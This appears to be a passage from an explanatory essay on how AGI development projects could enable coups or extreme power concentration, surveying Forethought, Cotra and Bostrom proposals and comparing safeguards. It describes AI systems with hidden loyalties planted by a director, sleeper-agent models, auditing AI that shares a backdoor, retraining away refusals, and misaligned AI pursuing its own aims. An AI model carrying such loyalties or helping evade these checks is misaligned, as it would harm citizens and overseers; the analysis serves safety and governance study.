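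All of these dangers appear in a story about "Project Prometheus", a merged American project in 2030. Its director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The military then buys drones and tanks that share this loyalty. When the president moves towards war, the director orders robots to surround the White House. Since the director turns on the elected president in this story, a plan that only limited the president's power over the project would not address all of these dangers.

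The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. However, Davidson and colleagues accept that in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would have been hard to slip a hidden loyalty into a leading model without colleagues noticing. They forecast that automated AI research will remove these obstacles. The military scenarios also need many capable robots, which may take much longer.

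Power could also concentrate without a coup, in which case soldiers would have no chance to prevent it by refusing orders. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and people grow rich, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what voters believe.

### Why one project could be more dangerous than several

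In Forethought's paper on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging the companies would concentrate power in several ways. It would remove rivals that have the expertise to recognise misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. It would also weaken the competitive pressure to sell better models sooner and at lower prices. The merged project could then hold back its best models, leaving everyone else with weaker tools for defending their interests.

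A merger would also bring the project closer to the White House, because a president can be much more deeply involved in one project than in five. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

Hidden loyalties would also be harder to catch if one project was far ahead, because only its own AI might be good enough to audit its systems, and that AI could share the hidden loyalty. If several developers had similar abilities, an army could use one company's models to monitor another's. This check would last only while the companies were roughly equal, and an intelligence explosion could quickly end that.

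Hadshar and Davidson suggest building some competition into a merged project. Many companies could adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from political lobbying or investing in media companies. They also suggest requiring any leading developer to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute has recently grown about elevenfold a year, so at that rate the buyers would be just under a year behind. During an intelligence explosion, the same gap might represent only weeks. The rule would therefore keep buyers closer to the leader than a fixed one-year delay would, but it would also create more copies of powerful models for thieves to target.

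They doubt that rules like these would be enough, because a powerful enough project could ignore them. Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. They hold this view loosely, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They write that they could be wrong if the government cannot secure several companies at once or regulate the race between them, or if someone designs a single project with robust limits. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent, though they acknowledge that many people put it higher.

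Their verdict depends heavily on that estimate, because if humans lose control of AI, it hardly matters who was supposed to be in charge. Having several projects also creates more chances for one to go wrong. If five developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one failure would be 23 per cent. The real figure would be lower because developers use similar methods, so they tend to succeed or fail together. But a merged project might carry out as many dangerous training runs as the five developers combined.

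Suppose a merger cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk that a few people seize power, and suppose both outcomes are equally bad. The merger then does more good than harm only if the risk of losing control starts above 15 per cent. If it starts at 10 per cent, the merger removes two percentage points of risk and adds three, so it does more harm than good. If it starts at 40 per cent, the merger removes eight points and adds three, so it is clearly worthwhile.

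Hadshar and Davidson would dispute that a merger reduces the risk of losing control of AI, since they expect it to intensify the race with China. A critic therefore has to show both that this risk is high and that centralising would reduce it. A power grab and a loss of control can also happen together. A plotter who gave AI control of the army might seize power and then find that the AI had aims of its own.

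### When a project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might gain power over other countries. It might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project could choose to give this power back, for example by publishing the model's weights, but nobody could force it to.

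For a small group to take power this way, the intelligence explosion would have to be fast, last a long time, and take place largely inside the project, without help from outsiders who could refuse to cooperate. If the project needed new chips from Taiwan halfway through, for instance, other governments could bargain for access to the weights. Forethought says only that the evidence cannot rule out an explosion of this kind.

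If such a project could let a small group take power, choosing who runs it could mean choosing who governs the world. Forethought prefers governments to companies because democracy is the best method anyone has tried for controlling political power, whereas companies' rules have never been tested for that purpose. It prefers several governments to one because the others could resist if one became more authoritarian.

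It also favours a coalition of democracies over a body that represents everyone, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and partly because most of the gain in representation comes from avoiding a single ruler. The nine founders in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million people between them. Moving from one ruler to that coalition multiplies the number of people represented by 760 million, while extending it to the whole world multiplies that number by only about 11. This is a good argument that autocracy is the worst outcome, but a weaker one for stopping at nine countries, which would leave more than seven billion people with no vote.

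Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the military. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31 per cent did. But opinion polls are only a rough guide to how governments would vote on an international board.

Votes in the coalition would be weighted, and the weights would be fixed. Under one person, one vote, a country could win control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed weights would prevent that, but Forethought accepts that they could become very unfair as populations change. It also wants the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, since people could design a much better world government after more thought and with AI's help.

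Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because the government of its country has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. A government project has no similar authority above it. Forethought still prefers a government project, partly because it expects officials to seize a successful company anyway, in haste and without allies.

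### Whether private companies would be safer

A government might not step in soon enough. Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a company a few months ahead when AI takes over AI research could soon have vastly more powerful systems than its rivals. The police and the army might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against that same AI. If the models were loyal to the chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the US government. The company could also keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons.

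*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use unreleased models, describes a similar danger in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to consolidate their power.

Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and fear of oligarchs is central to Ackerman's case for nationalisation. A president has to face elections and can serve only two terms, but elections are years apart, and someone with a superintelligent system might be able to take control between them. The government can arrest an executive who plots a coup, as long as its own forces don't depend on his AI, but a president who controls both the AI and the army is much harder to arrest.

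Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would have to check both. Selling the models would stop executives from keeping a secret advantage, but it would also give criminals and hostile states access to dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues propose a compromise in which auditors, safety institutes and trusted officials from different branches of government get access to the abilities that are too dangerous to sell.

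In Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, a privately owned company builds AGI under government rules. He sees an advantage in this because a major step needs consent from both the company and the government, while in a state project the government's consent is enough. If the company and the government each had an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse, the chance of both approving it would be 1 per cent.

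A company that relied on government favours would not be fully independent, and the company and the government could each veto only actions that need their consent. A company executive could build a hidden loyalty into the AI without telling officials, and a president could try to seize the company. The company's veto is therefore most effective if the company earns enough from other customers to survive a dispute with the government, and if courts protect it from retaliation.

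### Who would have to conspire

Rulers who fear a coup have often divided their forces among rival units so that none can easily seize power alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of a state that relies on AI, argues that dividing control of computing systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of regaining control. Checking for such a coalition is a version of the hitting-set problem in mathematics, which here means listing the ways others could stop a takeover and finding the smallest group that could block them all.

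There might be three ways to stop a state-run project. Its board could order a halt, which an engineer would carry out. A court could order one, which federal marshals would enforce. Congress could cut off the project's funding, and Treasury officials would stop the payments. The engineer, the marshals and the Treasury officials all work under the president, so if he could replace them with loyal people or loyal AI, he could block all three by himself. Allied governments, which he could not dismiss, would add a fourth way if they had the power to shut down data centres on their own soil.

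| Design | Who would have to conspire | How fewer people might succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | The leaders of several companies, or of one company and the government | One company gets far ahead of the rest |
| State-run | The president and the project's director | The president appoints a loyal director, or the director plants a hidden loyalty |
| Public-private | The president and the company's chief executive | The president seizes the company, or the executive deceives officials |
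| Allied consortium | The US government and enough partners to win a vote | The host country runs the model without its partners |
| Worldwide body | Several governments, probably including rivals | The host country or a few staff take the weights |

The state-run design looks like the weakest safeguard in this comparison, because a president who can choose and dismiss the director may not need a willing partner. In a partnership, the president would have to win over or overpower a partner with its own money and power.

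Of these designs, an allied consortium could require the largest conspiracy to take power, one that might span several democracies. Under the main text of MacAskill's plan, an American president would need five other founding governments to approve a major decision, and each might have to hide the plot from its own parliament. The draft treaty leaves out that requirement, so under it the president might not need their approval. Even with the requirement, a president who had the model weights, enough American data centres and loyal engineers could ignore the partners' votes.

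### What would still work against someone in control

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models not to help with coups, have outside auditors search the models for hidden loyalties, and secure their systems even against their own chief executives. They want governments to require these measures, buy military AI from several independent developers, and ensure that no one person commands enough military AI for a coup. If a government does centralise AI development, they recommend a public-private partnership over nationalisation, with oversight by the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries.

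80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that get in their way. How easily they could do so depends largely on who operates each safeguard.

A leader who controls a model's training could most easily remove the rules built into it. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law-review essay, compares this to the conscientious objection that society respects in soldiers and doctors. Such a rule could hinder an executive who only had permission to use the model, but one who could retrain it might produce a version that did not refuse.

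Someone must also interpret the rule when the law is unclear. A model that followed its authors' unstated intentions would give them secret power, while one that always deferred to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution, but recommend testing models on a very large number of difficult cases. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, treats the problem as part of a much older debate about how to check power. Political constitutions are a discouraging precedent, because they have rarely restrained a ruler when nobody else could enforce them.

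Audits and usage records mainly provide a warning. The project could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and give that fingerprint to several outside bodies, which could later check whether anyone had altered the model. A leader could refuse the check, but refusing would be suspicious. Like warnings from boards and whistleblowers, this one would be useful only if the people who received it could still act.

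Contracts are a stronger safeguard, but only against a government that respects the law. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that officials could not change a supplier's terms without its agreement, but the following year the Pentagon threatened to override Anthropic's terms. Buying from several companies makes hidden loyalties less dangerous, but it can also weaken this safeguard, because the government can avoid strict terms by choosing a more compliant supplier.

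The safeguards most likely to survive are those controlled by people the plotter does not command. A rival developer with a similarly capable model could expose a hidden loyalty or help defend the government's networks. Officers who each controlled a small group of robots could refuse to join in, as soldiers can now. Military suppliers could also act as a check, but only if they used AI from different projects to design their weapons, since otherwise a single hidden loyalty could compromise all of the suppliers' work. Allies could withhold their shares of a key or use a kill switch, though a host country that had already copied the weights might still be able to run the model.

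Each of these safeguards has a drawback. Keeping people in command slows an army that may have to fight a faster one, and a rival developer gives thieves another target. A leader who wanted to remove the safeguards could therefore cite sound military or security reasons, especially during a crisis.

Safeguards that a determined leader could remove might still prevent many attempts to take power. Davidson and colleagues expect many potential plotters to act only if they have an easy chance. They also argue that powerful people have a reason to accept limits now, while none of them knows who will control the most capable AI. That reason weakens once a project has a director and a clear lead, so the limits would be easiest to pass in the law that creates the project, although the president who signs it may already expect to control the project himself.
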